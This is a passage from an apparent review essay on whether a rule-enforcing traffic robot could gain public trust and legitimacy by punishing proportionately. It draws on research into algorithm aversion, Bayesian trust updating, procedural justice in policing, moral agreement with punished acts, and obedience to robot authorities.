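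Apologies also affect trust, which the Beta model does not account for. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered materials in a construction task. Trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and dropped to 57.0 after a failure. When the robot then apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, although the robot had given no further evidence of competence. In a second task, an apology recovered 38 per cent of the trust lost. A robot that withdraws a mistaken rebuke and apologises may therefore need far fewer than 20 good sanctions to regain trust.

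### What experience does to algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence against the accumulation hypothesis. The term refers to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model next to the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and got feedback on their accuracy, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus in ten new cases.

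Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting model perform were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster. This held in all four studies that varied what people saw, including two about airline traffic in which the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. Most participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

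The Beta model allows two explanations. People may have started with too high an opinion of the algorithm, or they may have counted its mistakes too heavily. Ratings from the first study give some support to the first explanation. People who had not seen either the algorithm or themselves perform rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among people who had seen both perform, the ratings were almost equal, at 2.63 and 2.66. People who expect an excellent forecaster and see a decent one should lose some confidence in it. But participants' own larger mistakes hardly reduced their confidence in themselves, which suggests that they also judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own.

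If disappointment is the cause, the problem is smaller for a robot that punishes, because the courtroom experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that people already expect little of a machine judge. If the cause is a double standard, the robot will always get less credit than a human with the same record.

More recent research suggests that the double standard may disappear with repeated use. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or their own judgement. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this decrease was smaller than the increase after they made a mistake themselves. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from the 2015 experiments. In a laboratory experiment, Lin then found that feedback moved people towards human judgement when they made a single choice, as Dietvorst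 and colleagues' participants did, and towards the algorithm when they chose repeatedly.

*Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* also found that participants used an algorithm more over time. They predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, and could get help from the algorithm, which was right 70 per cent of the time. They had money at stake and got feedback after every round. Their use of the algorithm seems to have grown partly because they found out how poor their own predictions were. An onlooker at a crossing doesn't get this kind of feedback, because she never has to sentence anyone and nobody tells her that the sanction she had in mind was wrong.

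People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a long record of decisions. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which 1,351 participants repeatedly chose between lotteries with advice from a human and an algorithm. They learned to prefer whichever adviser steered them towards the option that was better most of the time, even when that option was worse on average. This often overturned their initial preference for the human or the algorithm. A robot that handles 99 minor cases correctly and makes a ruinous mistake in the hundredth might therefore earn a better reputation than one that makes frequent but trivial mistakes.

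Not all the evidence shows improvement. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that prior experience lowered trust in decision aids, but reported this only briefly, in a conference poster. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general liking for them fits the results. The studies with repeated choices and clear feedback are the most favourable to Kim and Phillips, but people punished by a robot will often face repeated decisions without clear feedback.

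In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people made more use of algorithms that were labelled as able to learn. This makes sense because an early mistake is poor evidence of how a machine performs once it has improved. The Beta model assumes constant ability, so it would always count that mistake against the robot. If the robot learns from the public, as proposed, telling people that it is still learning might protect its reputation, although a rider may dislike hearing that it was still learning when it fined him.

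### Whether the "AI" label wears off

Experience could erase people's initial bias against a machine or leave it intact, depending on where the bias enters the model. If it affects only the starting tallies, an onlooker might begin with a competence estimate of 0.60 for a police officer and 0.40 for a robot. After 100 fitting sanctions from each, all counted equally, her estimates would be 0.98 and 0.97. If she instead counts each of the officer's mistakes once and each of the robot's five times, and 95 per cent of each one's sanctions fit, her estimates will settle at 0.95 for the officer and 0.79 for the robot, and more exposure will not close the gap.

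In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested whether labeling a player as human or AI matters in repeated play. Three people and a computer program played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

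The label made almost no difference to contributions. Across 236 participants, average contributions in the two conditions were within half a token of each other, and a statistical test ruled out a gap of more than five tokens. In both conditions, contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40, as they usually do in this game.

The program's conduct made no significant difference to how much people gave. They gave about as much alongside a program that contributed nothing as alongside one that contributed everything. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done, and Mutzner and colleagues suggest that this is why the label had so little effect. The experiment therefore can't show whether people soon stop caring about labels and respond to conduct, or whether a good record overcomes a label.

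When people can see what a machine partner does, knowing that it is a machine seems to matter more. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people repeatedly played a cooperation game with one partner. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot. A police robot is easy to recognise as a machine, so it is closer to the identified bots in this experiment than to the anonymous fourth player. However, the machines in both experiments had no authority over people and did not punish them.

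### When nobody knows the right punishment

Every trial in the detection and memory experiments had a right answer, such as whether a photograph contained a person, and participants soon learned what it was. The Beta model depends on this feedback, because the observer has to know whether to count each of the machine's decisions as a success or a failure.

Some of a robot's decisions can be checked against evidence. Whether a rider's front wheel was past the line is a question of fact, and a video can show that a faulty sensor led the robot to rebuke the wrong person. But no later event will show whether a rebuke was a fitting response, or that the right sanction was a 4 rather than a 6. If the rider never crosses the line again, the sanction may have deterred him, but that doesn't show that he deserved it.

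The onlooker therefore has to judge the robot's sanctions by her own opinion. She considers a sanction "fitting" if she would have chosen it herself, so her judgment of the robot's competence reflects only how often it agrees with her.

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied which advisers people prefer when they cannot check the advice. In nine experiments with 360 participants, people got to know two computerised advisers and then chose which one to hear from. In one task, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots, without being told whether they were right. One adviser agreed with them more often than the other, and they chose it 61 per cent of the time, although the two were equally accurate. In a history quiz, the figure was 63 per cent without feedback and 52 per cent with it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

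Jaquiery and Yeung also had people choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. People overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser when they received feedback, but their choices varied widely when they didn't.

An adviser's agreement with a person is a sign of accuracy, as long as both are better than chance and make their mistakes independently. In the dots task, participants were right 71 per cent of the time before hearing any advice. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with them 62.6 per cent of the time, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree only 54.2 per cent of the time. Without any feedback, participants slightly preferred the more accurate of two advisers, choosing it 57 per cent of the time.

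This defence is much weaker for sanctions. People who share a prejudice against delivery couriers will agree with a robot whose decisions reflect that prejudice, but their agreement doesn't show that the decisions are accurate. If two people disagree because one cares more about deterrence and the other about mercy, it isn't clear that either is mistaken.

As a result, experience could drive people's beliefs apart. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 0.40 and weigh mistakes as in the table above. Ana thinks a level-3 sanction is right for stopping past the line, but Ben thinks it should be a level 6. They watch the robot impose ten level-3 sanctions for this. Ana moves to 0.80 because she considers all ten fitting, while Ben considers none of them fitting and drops to 0.04. A researcher who averaged their answers would get 0.42 and conclude that exposure had almost no effect.

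In Bayesian models, people who start with different opinions usually grow closer as they see more of the same evidence. Ana and Ben don't, because they disagree about what the evidence is. Kim and Phillips's hypothesis could still be true of each of them, since it concerns punishments that people perceive as fair. But it would predict a rise in the robot's standing only where most people already agree about what offenders deserve.

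A published scale of penalties would give Ana and Ben a common standard. They could then check whether the robot applied the scale correctly, and both might come to see the robot as competent at applying it. Ben would still think the scale was too lenient, but he would disagree with the people who wrote it, not with the robot.

### Evidence, familiarity and habituation

Opinions of a robot could also improve through mere familiarity, which should help a harsh robot as much as a fair one. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps repeating, and it affects behaviour more than opinion. A rider who hears the same rebuke at every crossing may stop noticing it, even if he would say that the robot is usually right. The three processes lead to different predictions:

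| Process | Opinion of a fair robot | Opinion of an unfair robot | Response to rebukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence | Improves | Worsens | Changes with opinion |
| Familiarity | Improves | Improves | May not change |
| Habituation | Need not change | Need not change | Weakens |

Riders may also learn how often the robot catches people, as drivers do from tickets, but that belief is about its vigilance rather than its judgement.

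The distrust caused by false alarms is easy to confuse with habituation. People who ignore a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever someone makes toast still hear it, but they have learned from repeated false alarms that it is usually wrong. If they ignore an alarm that has always been right, habituation is the more likely cause.

The least reliable version of Chung and Yang's detector was right in 62 of 100 rounds. It announced "Danger" 44 times, and 36 of those alarms were false. It announced "Clear" 56 times and was right in 54 of them. A sensible participant would have doubted the alarms and believed the all-clears, and a single trust rating can't capture both attitudes. Chung and Yang reported how often participants accepted the detector's judgment over the whole experiment, so their results don't show whether compliance with its alarms fell over time.

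A robot that punishes could have the same problem, because most people it watches have done nothing wrong. Suppose that one rider in 20 stops past the line, and that the robot correctly judges 95 per cent of offenders and 95 per cent of innocent riders. Out of 10,000 riders, 500 are offenders, and it rebukes 475 of them. It also rebukes 5 per cent of the 9,500 innocent riders, which is another 475, so half of its rebukes are mistaken. Onlookers notice the rebukes but not the thousands of riders it correctly left alone, so to them the robot seems to be right only half the time.

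People rarely find out which of a machine's decisions were mistaken. *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, from Neuroscience News, describes research at ESMT Berlin, a business school, on decision-makers who often never learn whether a machine's recommendation was correct, especially when they don't act on it. The missing feedback biases what they learn. When a robot at a crossing wrongly rebukes riders, they know it made a mistake, but most onlookers may assume it was right. The robot could therefore lose those riders' respect while keeping everyone else's.

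Methods for separating these processes are still new. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that many studies have found that people's responses to an algorithm change with exposure, but that, to its authors' knowledge, there is no general framework for measuring such effects. It does mention a "post-period" design from 2015 that researchers used to study how people's responses to online advertisements change.

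To apply this design to robots, researchers could randomly assign crossings to one of two kinds of robot for three months. One kind punishes in proportion to the offence, and the other punishes just as often but too harshly. Then all the crossings get the same robot. Because riders at both sets of crossings are now equally familiar with robots and face the same sanctions, any remaining difference in how competent they think the robot is must come from what they saw earlier. To check for habituation, the researchers could then change the robot's voice and wording. Riders who had merely stopped noticing the rebukes should start responding again, while those who had learned to distrust the robot should not.

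## What makes a machine's authority seem legitimate

After months of watching a robot, a rider could decide that it judges offences well and still think it has no right to judge her. Similarly, a retired judge may know what fine a careless parker deserves, but her neighbours don't have to pay the fines she hands out. Kim and Phillips's hypothesis holds only if the rider goes from respecting the robot's judgement to accepting its authority.

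A classification by the psychologists French and Raven helps to show how large this step is. It lists five forms of power over others: being able to reward them, being able to punish them, being an expert, being someone they identify with, and being someone they think has a right to be obeyed. *Security Robot Power and Acceptance* (Ye and Robert, 2025) applies these forms to security robots. In these terms, Kim and Phillips expect a robot that can punish to gain expert power by punishing well, and expect this expertise to become a right to be obeyed.

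Kim and Phillips recognise that both outcomes and procedures shape legitimacy, but they base their proposal on outcomes. They present proportionality as an alternative to giving people a hearing or making decisions more transparent. They thought those two measures could narrow the fairness gap between human and machine judges but not close it. Most research on why people accept the police and the courts has focused on procedures.

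### How fair treatment is supposed to build legitimacy

Tom Tyler set out the leading theory of perceived legitimacy in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who think the authorities treat them fairly come to see those authorities as legitimate. They then feel they ought to obey, whether or not anyone is likely to punish them, which is why Tyler's followers call this compliance voluntary. For example, a driver who thinks the police are entitled to enforce the speed limit has a reason to keep to it even on an empty road with no speed cameras.

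*Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, a systematic review, lists four main elements of fair treatment, or procedural justice: letting citizens participate, deciding neutrally, conveying trustworthy motives, and showing dignity and respect. A driver can receive all four and still get a ticket. For example, the officer listens to her explanation, treats her like everyone else, says he is worried about the school around the corner, and stays polite.

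Neutrality should be a traffic robot's strength. Chen and colleagues recount that the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers took over some of the work of judges, since people suspect judges of prejudice. Participation is harder, because a robot that only issues reminders gives a rider no chance to explain herself. Respect depends on the wording, and even a polite rebuke may be humiliating in front of a crowd. Trustworthy motives are the hardest to apply to a robot. It has no motives, so a rider who asks why it is there will probably think about the motives of the city that bought it.

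### Whether the link is causal

The broadest evidence on human authorities comes from a meta-analysis of 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018. People who saw the authorities as fairer also tended to see them as more legitimate and to comply more with the law. In the studies that followed people over time, fairness still predicted legitimacy and legitimacy still predicted compliance, but fairness had no reliable link to compliance once legitimacy was accounted for. Tyler's theory predicts this pattern. But the results varied widely between studies, and there were modest signs that journals had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

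These are still correlations. A man who grew up in a family that hated the police may, for that reason alone, remember a routine traffic stop as unfair, regard the police as illegitimate and ignore their orders. A more polite officer would not have changed any of this. Nagin and Telep (2020) make a similar argument in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*. They see a lack of evidence that policies which make police treat people more fairly change perceptions of legitimacy and thereby increase compliance. They think those perceptions come from a lifetime of historical, cultural, community and family influences, which one or more meetings with the police can't be expected to outweigh.

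Tyler had replied to an earlier version of this critique in 2017. He largely agreed that there were few experiments on policing, but argued that experiments and other causal research in other fields gave enough support to go ahead with reforms. Nagin and Telep answered that the lack of experiments was never their main complaint. Their point about lifelong influences would stand even if researchers ran more trials.

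A study of young offenders lends weight to their side. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, analysed seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 people who were 16 on average. They separated each person's usual opinion from the ups and downs around it. In simplified form, their model for a person's view of police legitimacy in each round was:

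legitimacy now = *a* × legitimacy last time + *b* × fairness last time

All three quantities are measured as differences from each person's own average. If fair treatment builds legitimacy, *b* should be positive, because a person who found the police unusually fair in one round should find them unusually legitimate in the next. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith rarely found this. Past views of legitimacy did predict later ones, and stable differences between people explained much of the rest of the association.

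This need not contradict the meta-analysis. People who think well of the police at 16 may still do so at 18, and that alone would make early fairness ratings predict later legitimacy across a group. Kim and Phillips need a stronger effect, in which the same person's opinion rises after she sees fair decisions. The model tests for this change, though it would miss an effect that faded before the next interview, and young offenders may be an unusually hard group to win over.

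In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 28 officers and 120 crime hot spots in three American cities to either intensive training in fair treatment or standard conditions. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Residents of their areas were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, and recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other areas. But there was no significant difference in how legitimate residents thought the police were.

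Crime therefore fell without the change in opinion that is supposed to explain it. The people who stopped offending may have changed their minds without the survey showing it, since they may not have been among the residents surveyed. But the systematic review that lists the four ingredients found a similar pattern, in which police interventions improved people's satisfaction, cooperation and compliance with no clear gain in legitimacy.

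Some of the experimental evidence is positive. In a doctoral thesis, Posch concluded that the causal evidence supports a central role for procedural justice. The thesis used a randomised trial of policing in Scotland, four randomised experiments and a further experiment with a "parallel encouragement" design. In this design, researchers randomly vary the treatment in one group, and in another they also try to push the intervening belief up or down, which makes mediation easier to prove. The participants in the experiments were recruited online in Britain and the United States, and their answers may be easier to shift than the opinions of people who deal with the police where they live.

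Nagin and Telep's objection may be weaker for robots. Most people have a lifetime of impressions of the police but almost none of robots that enforce rules. In the Beta model from the previous section, someone with small starting tallies changes her mind quickly, so a robot's conduct could affect her opinion of it more than an officer's conduct affects her opinion of the police. This holds only if she treats the robot as something new. If she sees it as police equipment, she applies her existing opinion of the police to it.

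Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair treatment does much to prevent predatory crimes against people and property, because the laws against these already have lasting legitimacy. A rule about stopping half a metre behind a painted line has much less moral force, so minor traffic rules are a good place to look for an effect of legitimacy on compliance, if there is one.

### Whether fair outcomes are enough

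None of this shows that Kim and Phillips chose the wrong kind of fairness. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that three decades of research have produced little evidence that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes for gaining public cooperation. Researchers have repeatedly linked procedural fairness to legitimacy, but even a strong link doesn't show that fair outcomes matter less.

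Fair outcomes and fair procedures also affect each other. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship* (2015) reports that in some earlier studies, people reacted especially badly when both the outcome and the procedure were unfair, while in others they reacted especially well when both were fair. As the title indicates, which pattern appears depends on how much people trust the authority. A finding about a long-established court therefore may not apply to a new robot, and how much a proportionate fine helps the robot's standing could depend on how it reached the decision.

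People can see a robot's procedures more easily than they can judge its outcomes. An onlooker rarely knows what sanction a rider deserved, but she can hear whether the robot let him speak and whether it gave a reason. If she uses these signs to guess whether the sanction was right, a robot could gain legitimacy from good procedures despite mediocre outcomes, and excellent outcomes could earn it little credit.

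### A hearing before a machine

Chen and colleagues' courtroom experiments separately varied whether participants read that John had a hearing and how the story described the judge's reasoning. When the judge was an algorithm, a hearing meant that John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used the hearing to evaluate his credibility and emotions. The story described the reasoning either as a flowchart from which anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered, or as too complex to describe in simple terms.

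The larger experiment, about bail, gives the clearest results. The averages below, on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, follow from Chen and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

On average, a hearing raised ratings by 0.287 points and interpretable reasoning raised them by 0.295. The first experiment gave almost the same figures. People valued the procedures even though John lost his case in every story. This fits Tyler's view that fair treatment can make a bad result easier to accept.

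But the two features helped human judges at least as much as they helped the algorithm, and the differences in benefit weren't statistically significant. Adding a hearing for both human and algorithmic judges would therefore leave the gap about the same. The gap closes only when the algorithm has features that the human judge lacks. Together the two features added about 0.58 points, almost exactly the size of the gap, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm with both and a human judge with neither. They call this "algorithmic offsetting".

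How much a hearing before a machine helps depends on what people would get otherwise. In a criminal court, a human judge normally holds a hearing, so the machine would still seem less legitimate. With minor traffic penalties, the alternative may be a form letter. Chen and colleagues point out that machine hearings could be cheaper, so a city might offer them in cases where it would never pay for a human judge.

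The legal theorist Lon Fuller would have found such a hearing suspect. He thought adjudication was special because it lets the affected person present proofs and reasoned arguments, which seems pointless before a machine that can't respond to reasons. Most lay participants evidently didn't find it pointless, but they were reading about someone else's single hearing. A rider who has explained herself to the same robot ten times and lost every time may doubt that her explanations affect its decisions.

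Giving reasons also makes decisions seem fairer outside the courtroom. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach tested three kinds of public decision with 4,250 participants and found this effect whether a person or a machine had made the decision. A robot that says "you stopped past the line, where people with pushchairs cross" might therefore seem fairer than one with the same record that gives no explanation. All these studies measured perceived fairness, so they are evidence about legitimacy only if people who find a machine fairer also accept its right to decide.

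### Respect and rewards

People may react to a robot's manner as well as its procedures. Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher interviewed in SKEMA's *Pr. Valentina Pitardi* (2025), found that people are less likely to follow instructions from robots than from humans, largely because they feel less fairly treated. She attributes this to *interactional justice*, or how fairly one party treats another in person.

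*Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) examines interactional fairness and distributive (outcome) fairness in security robots. Designers of robots that punish should concentrate on getting the size of the penalty right if trust depends mainly on distributive fairness, but if it depends mainly on interactional fairness, even a proportionate fine will achieve little when the robot delivers it rudely. Trust would still not amount to legitimacy, because a shopper can trust a security robot to be accurate and still think that a shopping centre shouldn't use one.

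Kim and Phillips's robot only punishes, but a robot could also reward people. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) examines how a security robot's ability to offer rewards affects public acceptance and trust. A robot that gave careful riders a voucher might well be popular, but in Suchman's terms its legitimacy would be based on self-interest and could disappear if the vouchers stopped. To find out whether the rewards had also won moral approval, a researcher would have to stop them and see whether people still thought the robot should be there.

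### Punishing what people approve of

People may care less about how an authority decides and delivers a punishment than about whether the act deserved punishment at all. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested this in five online experiments with 2,339 people, mostly white Americans.

In the first experiment, all participants read about a man named John who protested peacefully in a park with a megaphone and broke a public conduct law. The local police gave him a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. In one version, John protested against government corruption, and most people in the park supported him. In the other, he protested against laws that ban animal cruelty, and most people opposed him. The law, the conduct and the penalty were the same in both versions.

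Participants then rated how legitimate the police were, how much they trusted them, and how fair and honest they seemed. Alam and Rai averaged these three ratings into a legitimacy score. They also asked participants to imagine this was their own police department and say how far they would comply with its orders and improve their behaviour if it penalised them.

The second experiment addressed the worry that participants who sided with John might expect more bad laws from the same police. This time the police announced a specific new rule, closing the park from 8 pm to 8 am with a $100 citation for violators, and participants said whether they would comply with it.

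The third experiment also varied the police department's reputation. Some participants read that it was widely respected for its transparency and fairness, while others read that it was often criticised for corruption and bias. The fourth experiment repeated this with 272 people who had criminal records, since they might care more about whether the police are fair.

The fifth used a milder issue. John handed out fliers without a permit, urging people either not to litter or to feel free to litter, and received a $500 fine and ten hours of service. This version left out public opinion and government corruption, because a story about corruption could have made the police themselves look bad. The averages, on seven-point scales, were:

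| Experiment | Legitimacy: agreeable cause | Legitimacy: disagreeable cause | Compliance: agreeable cause | Compliance: disagreeable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protest | 3.15 | 4.50 | 4.78 | 5.49 |
| 2. New park rule | 2.95 | 4.35 | 5.48 | 5.93 |
| 3. Police reputation | 3.24 | 4.34 | 4.80 | 5.34 |
| 4. Criminal records | 2.81 | 4.00 | 4.31 | 5.24 |
| 5. Fliers | 3.36 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 5.12 |

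In every experiment, participants rated the police more than a point lower on legitimacy when the police had punished someone whose cause the participants shared. They were also less willing to comply, by about half a point to a point. A good reputation raised legitimacy by less, for example from 3.48 to 4.10 in the third experiment, and had no significant effect on willingness to comply in any of the three experiments that tested it.

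Alam and Rai describe an earlier national survey experiment in which Americans imagined the Supreme Court either upholding or overturning legal abortion. Letting people have their say made the decision seem more legitimate only to those without strong moral convictions on abortion. Those with strong convictions mostly judged the Court by whether it agreed with them. The flier experiment goes further and suggests that something similar happens with litter, which few people feel as strongly about.

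### Two difficulties with the explanation

Alam and Rai conclude that moral agreement affects compliance through perceived legitimacy. In the third experiment, siding with John lowered perceived legitimacy by 1.09 points, and each additional point of legitimacy was associated with 0.50 more points of compliance. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 0.55 points in compliance, which accounts for the entire difference.

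The experiment on reputation casts doubt on this. A good reputation raised legitimacy by 0.62 points, so compliance should have risen by about 0.31 if legitimacy drives it at the same rate, but it hardly changed. Perhaps something other than legitimacy, such as anger about the punishment, lowered compliance when participants agreed with John. Or the bad reputation may have made people respect the police less but fear them more, with opposite effects on compliance. The legitimacy score can't help distinguish these explanations because it includes trust and fairness, which Kim and Phillips place earlier in the causal chain.

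The other difficulty is that the police may have lost legitimacy because they over-punished, which would support Kim and Phillips. Participants who read about the corruption protest rated John's act 2.03 out of 7 for wrongness, compared with 4.56 for the other protest, so a $1,000 fine is much further from what the first act deserves. Alam and Rai described the penalty as severe in every story, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a $5 fine for an act that people admire would have reduced legitimacy as much. Even a small fine would presumably be disproportionate if people think the act isn't wrong at all.

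Alam and Rai also note that their manipulation of moral agreement was stronger than their manipulation of reputation, even in the last experiment. A single sentence about a department's reputation is a weak substitute for years of fair treatment. They also didn't observe any behaviour. Still, the effect on legitimacy was large and appeared all five times, which makes this evidence stronger than most of the evidence on fair procedures.

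### What this means for a consistent robot

A robot could lose legitimacy by applying rules consistently. Suppose many cyclists see nothing wrong with rolling a metre past the line when the crossing is empty. A police officer might ignore this, but the robot rebukes every one of them. Even though the rebukes are accurate, these cyclists will see each one as another example of the robot punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

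In the Beta model, the mix of rules a robot enforces could greatly affect an onlooker's estimate. The sceptical onlooker from the previous section started at 0.40. Her estimate will settle at about 0.64 if she accepts the rule behind 90 per cent of the robot's sanctions, but at about 0.17 if she accepts the rule behind only half of them, even if the robot makes no factual errors. A city that wants people to accept its robots might therefore start with rules that almost everyone supports, such as keeping out of ambulance lanes, and leave contested ones to officers.

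This assumes that reactions accumulate, which no one has tested with moral disagreement. Each participant in Alam and Rai's experiments read about one punishment. Months of rebukes could deepen the resentment, but riders might get used to the rule and stop questioning it, or even come to agree with it.

It's also unclear whether people would blame the robot. In the stories, the police "determined that John deserved" the penalty, so they had a choice. Riders may see a robot that clearly has no choice as a messenger, and direct their anger at the officials who wrote the rule. The published scale of penalties suggested earlier would help the robot only if people distinguished between choosing a penalty and applying a fixed one.

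### Earned and borrowed legitimacy

A machine can earn legitimacy itself or borrow it from whoever deploys it. A rider may accept a robot's warning because it has been right about her before, which is earned legitimacy, or because it wears a police cap, in which case she is responding to the authority of the police. The same distinction applies to an algorithm that refuses a refund on behalf of a court or sets shifts on behalf of an employer. Kim and Phillips are concerned with earned legitimacy, but a survey question about whether a robot is legitimate will measure both kinds.

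A traffic sign has no competence or record of good decisions, but drivers obey its borrowed authority because they know who put it there. According to the title of the interview with Pitardi, people "would rather obey a sign than a robot". If so, a robot's apparent independence may be a disadvantage. Unlike a sign, a talking robot can seem to give orders itself rather than pass them on from the authorities, so people may question its right to give them.

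The best evidence that machines can gain legitimacy from human oversight comes from the 2026 courtroom experiments, in which human review mostly closed the fairness gap. The experiments compared thorough and brief reviews by a judge, and even minimal scrutiny was enough. Chen and colleagues warn that this invites "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate.

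A careful review reassured people no more than a quick one, which suggests they were responding to the judge's position rather than the quality of the decision. A more charitable reading is that they assumed even a quick look would catch the worst mistakes. Either way, their trust in the algorithm couldn't have come from its record, because they knew nothing of its past decisions.

Giving reasons could also let a machine borrow authority from whoever made the rule it applies. A letter that explains a refused benefit by citing the regulation reminds the reader that a legislature made the rule. Part of the improvement that Henning and Langenbach found might come from this reminder, and part from evidence that the machine had considered the case properly. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing a reason that only cites the rule with one that only discusses the facts.

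Distrust of an institution can also extend to the machines it uses. Marcu, Lin and colleagues recount in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* how the New York Police Department cancelled its contract for Digidog, a four-legged robot, after its use frightened people and caused a backlash. The case doesn't show how much of the fear came from the robot and how much from who was using it. But a police force that people distrust is unlikely to make a new machine seem legitimate. Distrust may also explain why human review had an incomplete effect among Black liberal participants in the 2026 experiments, if they had less confidence in human judges to begin with.

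Researchers could separate the legitimacy a robot earns from the legitimacy it borrows from its deployer by changing who deploys it. Suppose that for three months a robot patrols a square for the police and an identical one patrols a similar square for a private security firm, with the same rules and the same proportionate sanctions. At first, any difference in their perceived legitimacy must come from the deployers. If the robots are earning legitimacy of their own, this difference should shrink as people see more of their decisions. The researchers could then swap the robots' badges, change nothing else, and tell people about the swap. Each robot should keep whatever legitimacy it has earned, even though its borrowed legitimacy now depends on the new deployer.

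Hangzhou's robots have looked like police from their first day, so a survey of riders there would mix their views of the robots with their views of the police. If riders' opinion of the robots improved over the year, the reason could be fair decisions by either the robots or the city's officers.

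## Whether legitimacy leads people to comply

The last step of Kim and Phillips's hypothesis holds only if seeing a robot as legitimate makes people more likely to do what it says. But a rider can believe that a robot has the right to order her back behind the line and still ride on because she is late for work.

Tyler's theory predicts that people are more likely to comply with the police and the courts when they see them as legitimate. Early research on robots mostly tested the simpler question of whether people obey a robot in a position of authority. But people may think a robot shouldn't be in charge, and so not see it as legitimate. This may be why the results conflict.

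### Robots in charge

*Persuasive Robots Should Avoid Authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) found that a robot in charge influenced people less than a robot helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that 32 people took part and that the robot was Pepper, the humanoid from the Battleship videos. For some participants, Pepper was the experimenter and the only one they dealt with. For others, the lead researcher ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants did three tasks twice, and Pepper suggested answers. In one round it offered money for correct answers, and in the other it took money away for wrong ones.

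Pepper was also less persuasive when it imposed penalties than when it gave rewards, though it penalised people for being wrong, not for disobeying. Saunderson and Nejat link the difference to prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid a loss. If Pepper's suggestion seemed safer than their own estimates, people would accept it when they had money to win and gamble on their own estimates when they had money to lose, even if they didn't resent the penalties.

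Saunderson and Nejat suggest three reasons why Pepper did worse as an authority. People may not have seen it as legitimate, may have found it domineering, or may have felt it threatened their autonomy. Saunderson favoured none of these outright in the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. He thought North Americans, who have no relationships or shared identity with robots, might struggle to see one as a legitimate authority. But he noted that the aversion seemed particularly strong among men, who in earlier studies had been more defiant towards authority figures than women. That fits a threat to autonomy better than a lack of legitimacy.

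Other experiments have suggested the opposite. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes earlier findings on robot authority as mixed. It mentions an experiment in which people worked with both a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority.

### Giving a robot the right to lead

In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to explain this conflict. They argue that people follow a robot leader when they accept its power as legitimate, and that power alone doesn't produce compliance. They tested this in three experiments with 431 people in all, and preregistered each one by recording their plans before collecting the data.

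The participants worked online with a virtual robot and made allocation decisions without knowing the best answer. Whoever had power controlled the final decision and the bonuses. In the first two experiments, Cao and colleagues gave this power to either a robot or a human. They made the power seem legitimate to some participants and illegitimate to others, and gave a third group no explanation.

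The study used two grounds for legitimacy, competence and procedural fairness. A leader might deserve the position because it is good at the task or because it got the position fairly. Participants answered on a continuous scale, so they could comply partly. For example, someone who would have allocated 30 tokens could settle on 50 if the leader wanted 70.

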